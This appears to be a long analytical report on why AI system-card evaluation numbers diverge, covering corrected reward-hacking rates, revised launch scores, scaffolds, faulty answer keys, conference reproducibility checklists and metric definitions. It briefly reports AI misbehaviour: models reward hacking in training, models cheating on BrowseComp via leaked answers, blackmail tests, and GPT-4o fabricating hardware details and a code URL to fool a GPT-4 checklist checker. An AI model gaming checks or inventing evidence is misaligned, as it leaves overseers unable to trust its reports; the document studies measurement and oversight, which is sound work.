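The correction reversed the comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In the original numbers, the prompt cut hacking by a factor of more than 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4, and Anthropic suggested that Opus 4 might be "more steerable." The corrected factors are about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4, so by the same reasoning Sonnet 4 might be the more steerable model. The broader finding that both models hack much less than Sonnet 3.7 still holds.

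Anthropic corrected the table but not its caption, which in the revised card still gives the ninefold reduction and lists Opus 4 as the best model with the prompt. The addendum's caption wrongly lists Sonnet 4 as the least prone to hacking in all categories, although in one training environment Sonnet 4 hacked 13% of the time and Opus 4.1 hacked 10% of the time.

Anthropic attributes the changes in the no-prompt column to a larger sample. For the other column it reports "an error" without describing it, and the right remedy depends on what the error was. If someone miscounted or copied the wrong figure, recomputing the rate from the run log would have exposed the mistake. If the harness sent the wrong prompt, recomputing the rate would still have given 5%, and someone would have had to read the logged prompts or repeat the test to find the problem.

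A claim record could also have helped catch the stale caption. The "over 9×" figure is calculated from two other numbers. If the record had stored it as 47 divided by 5, a validator could have flagged it as soon as either number changed.

The addendum also corrects a biological result, from a five-criterion test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Anthropic had reported wrong scores for criteria 1 and 4 in the Claude 4 card. In the addendum, it cites the same two criteria when it describes Opus 4.1 as still far from reliably passing the test, so the error affected the most reassuring part of the result. The correction note doesn't give the old scores, so readers have to compare charts in two documents to learn whether the models now look more or less dangerous.

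Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing both errors. But the 5% figure went uncorrected from May to August, and a reader who saved the original card would have no way of knowing it was wrong.

### OpenAI's launch-day revisions

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post on September 3, 2026, withdrew the post, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Some of the figures changed again by the next evening.

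| Score | First version | Republished version | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics), GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

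The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, is the closest of these to an ordinary safety number. Astra's rate was 66% lower than its predecessor's in the first version and 79% lower in the republished version.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points," depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. That is a reasonable excuse for a discrepancy in a score near 80%, but a much weaker one for a discrepancy in a rate near 4%, where two points is half the total. Many safety numbers are small rates, so a difference within that margin can still be a very large relative change.

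Readers also couldn't tell whether chance explained the difference. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't include the number of test items. With 500 items, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would mean 11 fewer errors, about the largest change that chance would commonly produce between two separate samples. With 5,000 items, chance would almost never produce the same percentage drop. OpenAI gave no specific reason for either change to the hallucination rate.

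It did explain the ExploitBench change. The 11.5% came from a reasoning level (a setting for how much the model thinks before answering) that customers couldn't buy for Sol. Both scores may therefore be accurate, and they looked contradictory because there was no field for the reasoning level. The 5.5% is more useful for comparing products, while the 11.5% is a better indication of what Sol could do for OpenAI's own staff or for someone who stole the model.

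The mathematics results are capability scores, and some of their movement comes from small samples. All six Tier 4 figures in the table are consistent with a set of 41 problems and one attempt at each. On that assumption, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, and the drop of almost ten points would be a difference of four problems.

Reuel and Hardy suspect that companies re-run tests under different conditions until they get a better score, which is known as "benchmaxxing." Haste explains the revisions at least as well. Some of them raised Anthropic's scores, such as Fable 5.1's on a health test, and OpenAI restored the less favorable hallucination rates. Separate teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, so someone could easily pick up the wrong file. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini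 that developers should report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

### When both sides accept the data

Perfect record-keeping would not settle some disputes. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether the model could help people create biological weapons. The participants were experts and students, and the task had five stages: thinking of a threat, obtaining materials, growing the agent, preparing it for release, and releasing it. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argued in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) that the data did show a significant effect for the experts.

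Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. But someone who runs five independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting at least one false positive. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five results has to meet a 1% threshold. According to Chan, OpenAI treated the five stages as separate tests and applied a correction of this kind.

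Chan objects that the stages are parts of a single task, so OpenAI should have added the results together. Doing so can change whether a result is significant. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4 raised the experts' scores at each of the five stages by 1.2 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation). No single gain would be significant, even without the correction. If the fluctuations were independent, the combined gain would be 1.2 × √5, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is significant even at the 1% threshold. In the real study the same people presumably attempted several stages, so their results weren't independent and the advantage of adding them would be smaller.

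Chan has the better argument. An attacker needs to get through every stage, and the experts with GPT-4 did better at all five. The correction also makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss. That tradeoff makes sense when a company wants to prove that its drug works, but less sense when it wants to show that its model isn't dangerous, because missing a real danger is more serious than raising a false alarm.

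A critic who sees the data can pick an analysis that gives a significant result, and a developer can pick one that doesn't. Recomputation would confirm both answers here, since both follow from the same scores. OpenAI could have prevented the argument by announcing before the study which result would count as the main one.

### Scores that run in opposite directions

Some safety scores go up as a model gets safer, and others go down. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a chart with the label "dishonesty rate" shows that model at 80.0%, the highest score in the comparison. Taken literally, the label makes it the most dishonest model shown. The test measures how models handle questions with false premises, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, treats the 80.0% as an honesty rate, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The chart's title and context also suggest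 that it shows honesty. The corrections Anthropic listed the day after the release don't include one for this label.

A careful reader can work out whether higher or lower scores on the chart are better, but a program that collects scores from many cards would probably store the label as printed and rank the models in reverse order. A metric definition could prevent this with one field recording whether higher is better.

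How large a change looks also depends on whether a score measures attacks resisted or attacks that succeed. VentureBeat compared how OpenAI and Anthropic report prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, which looks like a small decline. Expressed as attack success rates, the same scores are 3.7% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for the earlier model. Allowing for rounding, the newer rate is between 15 and 25 times as high.

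Converting the scores still doesn't make the two companies' results comparable. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, and zero when thinking mode was also off. Its tests used an attacker that adapted to the model's behavior, on four types of system. OpenAI tested one type, with attacks it already knew. Full records would show that the 3.7% and the 0.5% measure different things, but finding out which model is harder to hijack would require running the same attacks on both.

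### Which version took the test

The dispute over OpenAI's o3 concerns a capability score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model scored over 25%, while other models scored about 2%. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

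OpenAI's explanation was that the released o3 was "tuned for speed." Chen had also mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings," meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the December result as probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. So both scores could be right for the systems that produced them. Chen's qualification was easy to lose because it was spoken, while headlines attributed the 25% simply to "o3."

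A more suspicious explanation was that OpenAI's access to the benchmark had inflated its score. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Before the independent test, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said, according to The Decoder, that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without using the holdout set. If a model has trained on a test's answers, running the same test again will reproduce the inflated score, so the checker needs questions that the developer has never seen.

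In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. An attestation tied to a hash of the released weights would have been harder to get around than a completeness check, which wouldn't have caught a false model name.

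Using an outdated version of a rival model can also distort a comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with OpenAI's March 2023 scores for the original GPT-4. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo, the version then in use, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. He doesn't consider Anthropic's choice unreasonable, since OpenAI had published those scores itself.

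Safety tests have the same problem with versions. SecureBio's refusal rates of 2.1% and 100% came from variants of one checkpoint. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic says it ran its blackmail tests on in-training models that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. The disclosure is useful, but only Anthropic can judge how much the differences matter.

For dangerous capabilities, reporting the highest-scoring version can be the responsible choice. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that for many of these tests it reports the highest-scoring snapshot to avoid underestimating the risk. OpenAI's launch post for Astra also gave the maximum score at any effort level, but in that case a higher score was good publicity. Readers need to know the selection rule to tell whether a maximum score is a cautious estimate or makes the model look better.

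### Tools and prompts around the model

The largest gap among these disputes is between two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup of the benchmark's creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, and the live version gave 99.99%. Press coverage calls both setups a "harness", but Forlini describes OpenAI's as a set of tools the model can use, which makes it a scaffold in the terms used here.

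Constantin's headline goes too far, since the same scaffold presumably wouldn't take a weak model to 99.9%. The 62.7% was also well ahead of the score of any other publicly released model. It would be fairer to attribute the score to the model and scaffold together. The 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores shows that even a score on a plain multiple-choice test can depend on more than the model.

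Different prompts can produce smaller but still misleading differences in scores. OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU using chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason in steps before answering. Chan points out that the other models in the comparison had answered without it, and that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as those models. OpenAI disclosed its own method in the caption but didn't make clear that the others had used a different one.

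All of these are capability scores, but the ARC result also matters for safety. If a laboratory tested hacking or biology skills with a basic scaffold, it could get the equivalent of 62.7% and conclude that the model was below a danger threshold. A determined attacker might then build a better scaffold and get much closer to 99.9%. If the scaffold is recorded, readers can see that this could happen, but not how much better another scaffold would be.

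### Faulty answer keys

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

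This was one of the most carefully vetted tests in the field, and each problem could take a specialist hours or days. The scores could still be wrong without anyone being careless or dishonest. A developer could have published and signed every log and invited outsiders to repeat the test, and every check would have confirmed a score calculated from wrong reference answers.

MMLU is much older and easier, and researchers are still finding mistakes in it. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 69 cases all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review had caught 34 of the 63.

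Agreement among models is an easy way to find suspicious questions, but it misses many errors. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. With the 29 newly found errors, at least 114 keys were wrong, or 2.1% of the questions. Claude 3 Opus's published lead over GPT-4 on MMLU was only 0.4 points. The wrong keys probably lowered both models' scores about equally, so the ranking could still be right, but there isn't much reason to rely on it.

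Wrong answer keys are more worrying in tests of dangerous knowledge, because they usually make a capable model look weaker and therefore safer. If a third of the questions in a biology test had wrong keys, a model that knew the right answer to 90% of all the questions would score about 60%. A laboratory with a threshold of 75% would then wrongly conclude that the model was below it. In refusal tests, the equivalent fault is a harmless request labeled harmful, like the question about dating apps that Chouldechova and colleagues found.

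Even when the answer key is correct, evaluators have to decide how to score an answer that a model found by cheating. After Anthropic improved its cheating detector, it revised Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. For the single-agent score, it marked three more flagged solutions as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems with flagged solutions. Eight of the new answers were correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

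Under the single-agent rule, the team's score would have fallen to about 85.9%, a small difference. This is the best correction described here because Anthropic gives the old scores, the new scores and the reasons. Anthropic also states both rules, so a reader can see that they differ and estimate the effect.

### Causes and checks

The completeness check takes the least work and would have exposed more of these problems than any other check. A re-run is usually a stronger check, but it repeats a wrong answer key or a badly chosen analysis. In the table, "settled" means the check would have shown which number was right, or why both were right.

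| Case | Type | Missing or wrong detail | Check that would have exposed it | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 reward hacking, 5% or 19% | Safety | Unexplained error | Recomputation, or a re-run if the harness was at fault | Yes |
| Astra hallucinations, 4.2% or 2% | Safety | Number of items, reason for the change | Completeness, then recomputation | Probably |
| Sol on ExploitBench, 5.5% or 11.5% | Safety | Reasoning level | Completeness | Yes |
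| GPT-4 and bioweapons, significant or not | Safety | Main result not fixed in advance | None | No |
| Mythos Preview, honest or dishonest | Safety | Direction of the score | Completeness | Yes |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety | Same attacks on both models | Completeness shows the mismatch | No |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 25% or 10% | Capability | Version and computing power | Completeness or a re-run | Yes |
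| Llama 4, internal or public version | Capability | True identity of the model | Authenticity | Yes |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% or 99.9% | Capability | Scaffold | Completeness | Yes, but not which score to headline |
| FrontierMath and MMLU answer keys | Capability | Correct answers | None; experts had to review the questions | No |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Capability | Missed cheating, and two rules for handling it | Recomputation with the better detector | Yes, but not which rule is fairer |

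## What reproducibility checklists achieved at machine learning conferences

A checklist could have prompted developers to include many of the details missing from these disputes, such as the scaffold, the reasoning level and the number of test items. Machine learning conferences have used similar checklists since 2019. Conferences are a primary place to publish in computer science, and several large ones require authors to answer questions about their settings, error bars and code when they submit a paper. These conferences probably provide the best evidence on how a completeness check works at scale. Authors seem to report more than they used to, but it isn't clear that the checklists are the reason, and there is little evidence on whether the checklist answers are true.

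The conferences were responding to the familiar problem of researchers failing to reproduce each other's results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons for these failures, including missing code, vaguely defined metrics and selective reporting. It cites an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded 63.5% of the time. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. Authors may be more willing to help if they know their results are sound, but the gap also suggests that papers often leave out details only the authors know.

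### Who fills in the checklists and who reads them

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried a checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers. For the 2019 conference, it required authors to complete one when they submitted a paper and again for the final version if it was accepted. Authors answered "yes," "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment.

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader checklist, partly inspired by model cards, that also covers ethics and social impact. The 2026 version has 16 questions, and authors justify each answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the accepted papers.

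NeurIPS rejects a paper without a full review if it has no checklist. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors give a good reason, such as that error bars would have required too much computing. But the guidelines warn that reviewers won't look kindly on a "no" to whether the paper's claims match its results, or whether it gives enough detail to reproduce the main experiments. The template tells authors that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) only invites reviewers to use it.

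Some of the NeurIPS guidelines would suit a system card. Under these guidelines, authors should explain what variation their error bars capture, such as differences between repeated runs. They should also say whether the whole project, including failed or preliminary experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. A disclosure of extra computing lets readers know that unreported experiments exist, though not what their results were.

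The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several of the main conferences on natural language processing. Its shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, has a checklist of 18 detailed questions under five headings. One question is whether readers can tell if a result is a maximum, an average or a single run. Authors who answer "yes" must say which section has the information, and those who answer "no" must give a reason or supply what's missing.

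ACL's written penalties are stricter than those of NeurIPS. Under ACL Rolling Review's call for papers, incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. Its advice to authors says this has applied to badly completed checklists since December 2024, and lists ticking "yes" for everything as a common fault. ACL's conferences also began publishing the completed checklists with EMNLP 2025, under a policy described in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

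| Checklist | Who sees the answers | What can follow from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | Reviewers | Reviewers may mark the paper down |
| NLP conferences, 2020–2021 | Reviewers | Reviewers may mark the paper down |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers, then the public | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing; otherwise reviewers decide |
| ACL, since December 2024 | Reviewers, and the public since EMNLP 2025 | Possible desk rejection |

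AAAI, a general AI conference, began requiring its own checklist in 2021, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires one in its 2026 papers. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) note in *Reproducibility in NLP* that some computer vision conferences provided a checklist but didn't collect the answers.

### Why code sharing rose

The most notable change at NeurIPS was an increase in code sharing. Fewer than half of accepted papers came with code by the final deadline in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. Under a new policy, NeurIPS would "expect (but not require)" code from accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Companies had objected that their software was proprietary, but most papers with industry authors reported sharing code by the final deadline.

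The checklist probably wasn't the main cause. NeurIPS introduced it alongside the code policy and a challenge that invited outsiders to reproduce accepted papers, so a comparison of the two years can't separate their effects. Code sharing was becoming more common anyway. ICML, another machine learning conference, didn't adopt a version of the checklist until 2020, but 67% of its accepted papers in 2019 had code by the final deadline. That year it had encouraged authors to submit code and told them that reproducibility would count in its decisions, so a clear request from the organizers may have been enough.

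In 5,298 reviews, reviewers reported that the authors had provided code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate the paper. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers.

### Checklist answers and acceptance

Magnusson and colleagues analyzed a much larger set of answers, drawn from 10,405 checklists at four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist but didn't have to include any of the information in the paper.

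Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. When the researchers grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. Grouping makes the relationship look stronger than it is for a single answer. On average, papers that answered "yes" to a question had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate, and papers that answered "no" were 0.7 points below it.

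The pattern did not hold for the 664 papers with "yes" marked for every item. At each conference, their acceptance rate was between 3 and 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors were clicking through the form as fast as possible. The low acceptance rate is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that reviewers judged the papers and didn't just count the "yes" answers.

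None of this shows that completing the checklist improves a paper. Careful researchers probably report more details and do better work, so their papers would do well with or without a checklist. Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. When NeurIPS had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers independently in 2014, each group rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted.

Magnusson and colleagues also compared the checklist responses with an earlier study in which researchers had read 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist was introduced. Reporting was higher after its introduction for 8 of the 10 comparable items. But the later figures came from authors describing their own work rather than from researchers reading the papers. If authors overstated what they included, reporting would appear to rise even if nothing had changed. The rates barely moved during the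 year or so of checklist data, so any improvement seems to have come early.

A randomized trial would give a much better answer. A conference could give the checklist to half of its authors, then have people who don't know which authors received it check the papers for missing details. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so this seems feasible. A trial would be harder with system cards because only a handful of laboratories publish the important ones.

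About a fifth of the NLP submissions that didn't share code also didn't explain their evaluation metrics, according to their checklists, so readers may be unable to tell what the numbers mean. Nearly 1 in 11 of the submissions with new data neither shared the data nor described how the authors collected it, and reviewers still accepted 28.9% of those.

### Whether the answers are true

At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of submissions claimed to include code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of them. The other 28.5% went unconfirmed, even though this was one of the easiest checklist answers to verify. Those claims weren't necessarily false, because reviewers could have missed a link or answered carelessly. If 71.5% of claims were also confirmed at the NLP conferences, where 45.9% of submissions claimed to share code, about a third of submissions there would have confirmed code.

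In the largest recent study, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the public checklist answers from all 3,214 papers in the main track and the second-tier Findings track at EMNLP 2025. They found logical contradictions in 15.5% of the main-track checklists. For example, an author might say that the project used no code, data or models and then say that the paper documents them. The abstract puts the figure at 6%, apparently by mistake, since the counts in the text (281 of 1,809 papers) give 15.5%.

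They also report that 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were poor, but this figure is less convincing because they counted any explanation that was blank or had ten words or fewer as poor. Only 213 of the 2,074 explanations were blank, and a short one, such as "We trained no models", can be good.

All of these papers were accepted after ACL began threatening to reject papers over bad checklists, and authors knew that their answers would be public. Neither the threat nor the publicity prevented the contradictions. A simple program could have prevented them by disabling the detailed questions when an author answers "no" to the general one, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

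The format also made the answers hard to study. Authors enter them in an online form, but ACL publishes them as PDFs, so Jinnath and Zhao had to build software to extract them. One early version was right only about 75% of the time. The final version used a language model and made three errors in 2,911 items. The software would not have been needed if ACL had also published the form's data. System cards have the same problem when a table or chart is the only public record of a score.

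Jinnath and Zhao didn't test whether the "yes" answers were true, but they linked the answers to the sections that authors cited, so someone else could now test them. They noticed that some authors who claimed to discuss the risks of their work cited a section that covered only technical limitations.

### A language model as the checker

Checking checklist answers against thousands of papers would take people a long time, so NeurIPS tested whether a language model could help. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a voluntary tool offered to authors before the 2024 deadline. For each of the 15 questions on that year's checklist, GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and the justification, then wrote comments and a score that reviewers never saw.

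Authors submitted 234 checklists for 184 different papers. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after, about 70% found the tool useful and about the same share planned to make changes. But every checklist received a "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half did on 12 or more. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. In one case, the model's feedback treated a thought experiment as a real one and included a request for details of the setup.

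Forty papers went through the tool twice. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 of them, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some of these changes were probably improvements, but longer justifications aren't necessarily more accurate.

The researchers then tried to fool the tool by having another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds using the tool's feedback, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. One included an invented description of the hardware and another a made-up web address for the code, and the tool gave both full marks.

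Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A better checker could detect that the hardware in the justification doesn't appear in the paper. But if the paper repeated the same false description, even a perfect checker couldn't detect the error from the two texts alone. For the same reason, a checker for system cards would need the run log.

Authors can also use language models to write their checklist answers. *ConfReady*, by Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, describes a tool that drafts them from the paper. This could make the answers more complete, but it removes some of the benefit of making authors think about the questions.

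### Files that a program can check

A program can check a structured file more reliably than a paragraph. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's contents, structure and license, among other things, in a file that software can read. In 2025, the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track began requiring a Croissant file for new datasets. A validator can test whether the file follows the format and whether software can use it to load the data. MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, also has a program that checks submissions.

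NeurIPS is less strict in its main track. The 2026 handbook encourages authors who introduce new datasets to describe them in a standard format, such as Schema.org, which Croissant builds on, and to explain why if they can't.

Like any completeness check, a validator can pass a file that contains false information. For example, it would accept an incorrect "harmful" label on the request about dating apps.

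An automated check for invented references led ACL to reject over 100 papers it had already accepted. Language models sometimes make up citations, and *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports nonexistent references in almost 300 of more than 17,000 papers from ACL conferences in 2024 and 2025. Before ACL's 2026 conference, an automated system flagged suspicious references in accepted papers, and experts then checked each one by hand.

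This check worked because it relied on evidence outside the authors' control, and anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Most checklist answers and most safety numbers have no outside record to compare them with. ACL also had people confirm every flagged reference before rejecting a paper, which is sensible when a false alarm could keep someone's work from being published.

### Reviewers who run the code

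In artifact evaluation, authors submit their code and data, and reviewers try to reproduce the published results with them. Database researchers were doing this at their SIGMOD conference by 2008. The Association for Computing Machinery now awards badges to papers whose code is available or whose results others have reproduced. NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, gave 24.3% of its 2022 papers a badge for open-source code, which confirmed that the code was available but not that it reproduced the published results.

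Participants in the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility challenge went further than the checklist and tried to reproduce the results of accepted papers. They signed up for 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and 84 reports went through review. Many participants were students doing a course project. Pineau and colleagues didn't calculate a pass rate, because most reports found that some of a paper's claims held up better than others.

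Running the authors' code repeats any mistakes in it, such as an incorrectly calculated metric. Writing new code from the paper's description can expose such mistakes, but takes much longer.

AI agents may make both kinds of check much less work. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced CORE-Bench in 2024 to test whether agents could run the code from 90 published papers and answer questions about the results. At first the best agent scored 21% on the hardest level. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 42% with the researchers' own scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting errors in the grading raised the second score to 95%, and by December 2025 the researchers had declared the benchmark solved. CORE-Bench therefore had the same problems with scaffolds and answer keys as the tests described above.

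PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because agents have to write the code themselves. OpenAI graded their attempts to reproduce 20 papers against 8,316 separate requirements. Someone still has to decide what counts as a successful reproduction, even when an agent does the work.

| Design | What the checker looks at | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared answers | The author's answers and reasons | Forgotten details | False or careless answers |
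| Machine-validated files | Format, required fields and consistency | Missing values and contradictions | False values in the right format |
| Artifact evaluation | The code, data and results | Missing code and numbers that don't reproduce | Bad tests and unreported experiments |

### What carries over to system cards

A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but a laboratory writes, approves and publishes its own system card, usually on the day it wants to release the model. It could promise not to publish a card that fails a validator, but it could also waive that rule if it threatened a launch. ACL's experience suggests that even an outside body that can reject papers won't achieve much unless it checks the checklist answers.

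The rise in code sharing is more encouraging, because it happened without a strict requirement. If a few leading laboratories started publishing claim records, others might feel pressure to follow. The STREAM standard could also help by giving them a common list of what to report. But laboratories have more to lose than most authors, because they have to protect their models' weights and private test questions, while the code for a typical paper isn't worth much to a competitor.

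NeurIPS allows authors who present a closed-source model to limit access to it, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results." A system card could meet a similar standard if the laboratory gave an outside tester access to the model and the questions. The wording is vague, though, and a laboratory could argue that access to the public version of the model was enough. As SecureBio found, the public version may behave very differently from the one tested.

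Re-running a safety test should often take less computing than reproducing a machine learning paper, because the tester only has to run an existing model, while reproducing a paper can involve training one from scratch. The main obstacle is access, and the 85% and 4% replication rates suggest how much may depend on the laboratory's cooperation. AI agents could do much of the labor, but they would also need access to the model. If an agent runs on the same model it is testing, the tester also needs some reason to trust its report.

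The yes-or-no questions are the part of the checklists most worth changing. An author can answer "yes" to "Did you report the number of attempts?" without checking, and hundreds of NLP authors seem to have answered the whole form that way. A claim record would require the number itself, such as 1 or 392, which a program could then compare with the run log.

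## Defining the metric so that a computer can recompute it

A program needs more than the number of attempts to check a safety number. A good metric definition lets two strangers write separate programs, run them on the same log and get the same result. "Attack success rate" isn't enough, because researchers use it for several calculations.

The table lists what a metric's definition should specify, with example entries for a hypothetical test in which a laboratory sends each of 200 harmful prompts to a model five times. The list combines settings from common evaluation harnesses with researchers' recommendations, and no existing standard contains exactly the same items.

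| Part of the definition | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | One attempt at one prompt |
| Numerator | Attempts in which the model gave harmful help |
| Denominator | All attempts with a valid grade |
| Attempts per prompt | 5 |
| How attempts combine | Average of all attempts |
| Errors and refusals | Server errors excluded and reported separately; refusals count as safe |
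| Grader and threshold | Judge model, version and prompt; ratings of 3 or more out of 5 count as harmful |
| Direction | Lower is safer |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval, clustered by prompt |

### Attack success, refusal and pass@k

An attack success rate can count attempts or prompts:

- Rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ graded attempts
- Rate per prompt = prompts with at least one success ÷ prompts tested

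Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually describe the share of goals an attacker achieves, such as getting help with a phishing website, even though the name suggests a share of attacks.

The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of graded answers. It can differ from 100% minus the attack success rate because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. If a model gave 30 harmful answers, 950 refusals and 20 answers like that one, its attack success rate would be 3% and its refusal rate 95%. Whether a higher refusal rate is better depends on the prompts, since a model should refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones.

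Pass@k comes from programming tests, where it means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k also suits safety tests, with a harmful answer counting as a pass. A persistent attacker who can recognize a useful answer can pick it out of many attempts, much as a programmer can run each attempt to find one that works.

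For a prompt with *n* attempts and *c* successes, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all failed. The evaluator then averages the results over all prompts. Because *n* must be at least *k*, a test with five attempts per prompt can't directly show what would happen after 392 attempts.

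### Seven results from one log

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 attempts in the invented test succeed, spread across 18 prompts. Twelve prompts have one success, three have two, and three have four.

| Rule for combining attempts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Any success in five | 18 ÷ 200 | 9.0% |
| Any success in two (pass@2) | (12 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 1) ÷ 200 | 4.95% |
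| At least two successes | 6 ÷ 200 | 3.0% |
| Majority of attempts | 3 ÷ 200 | 1.5% |
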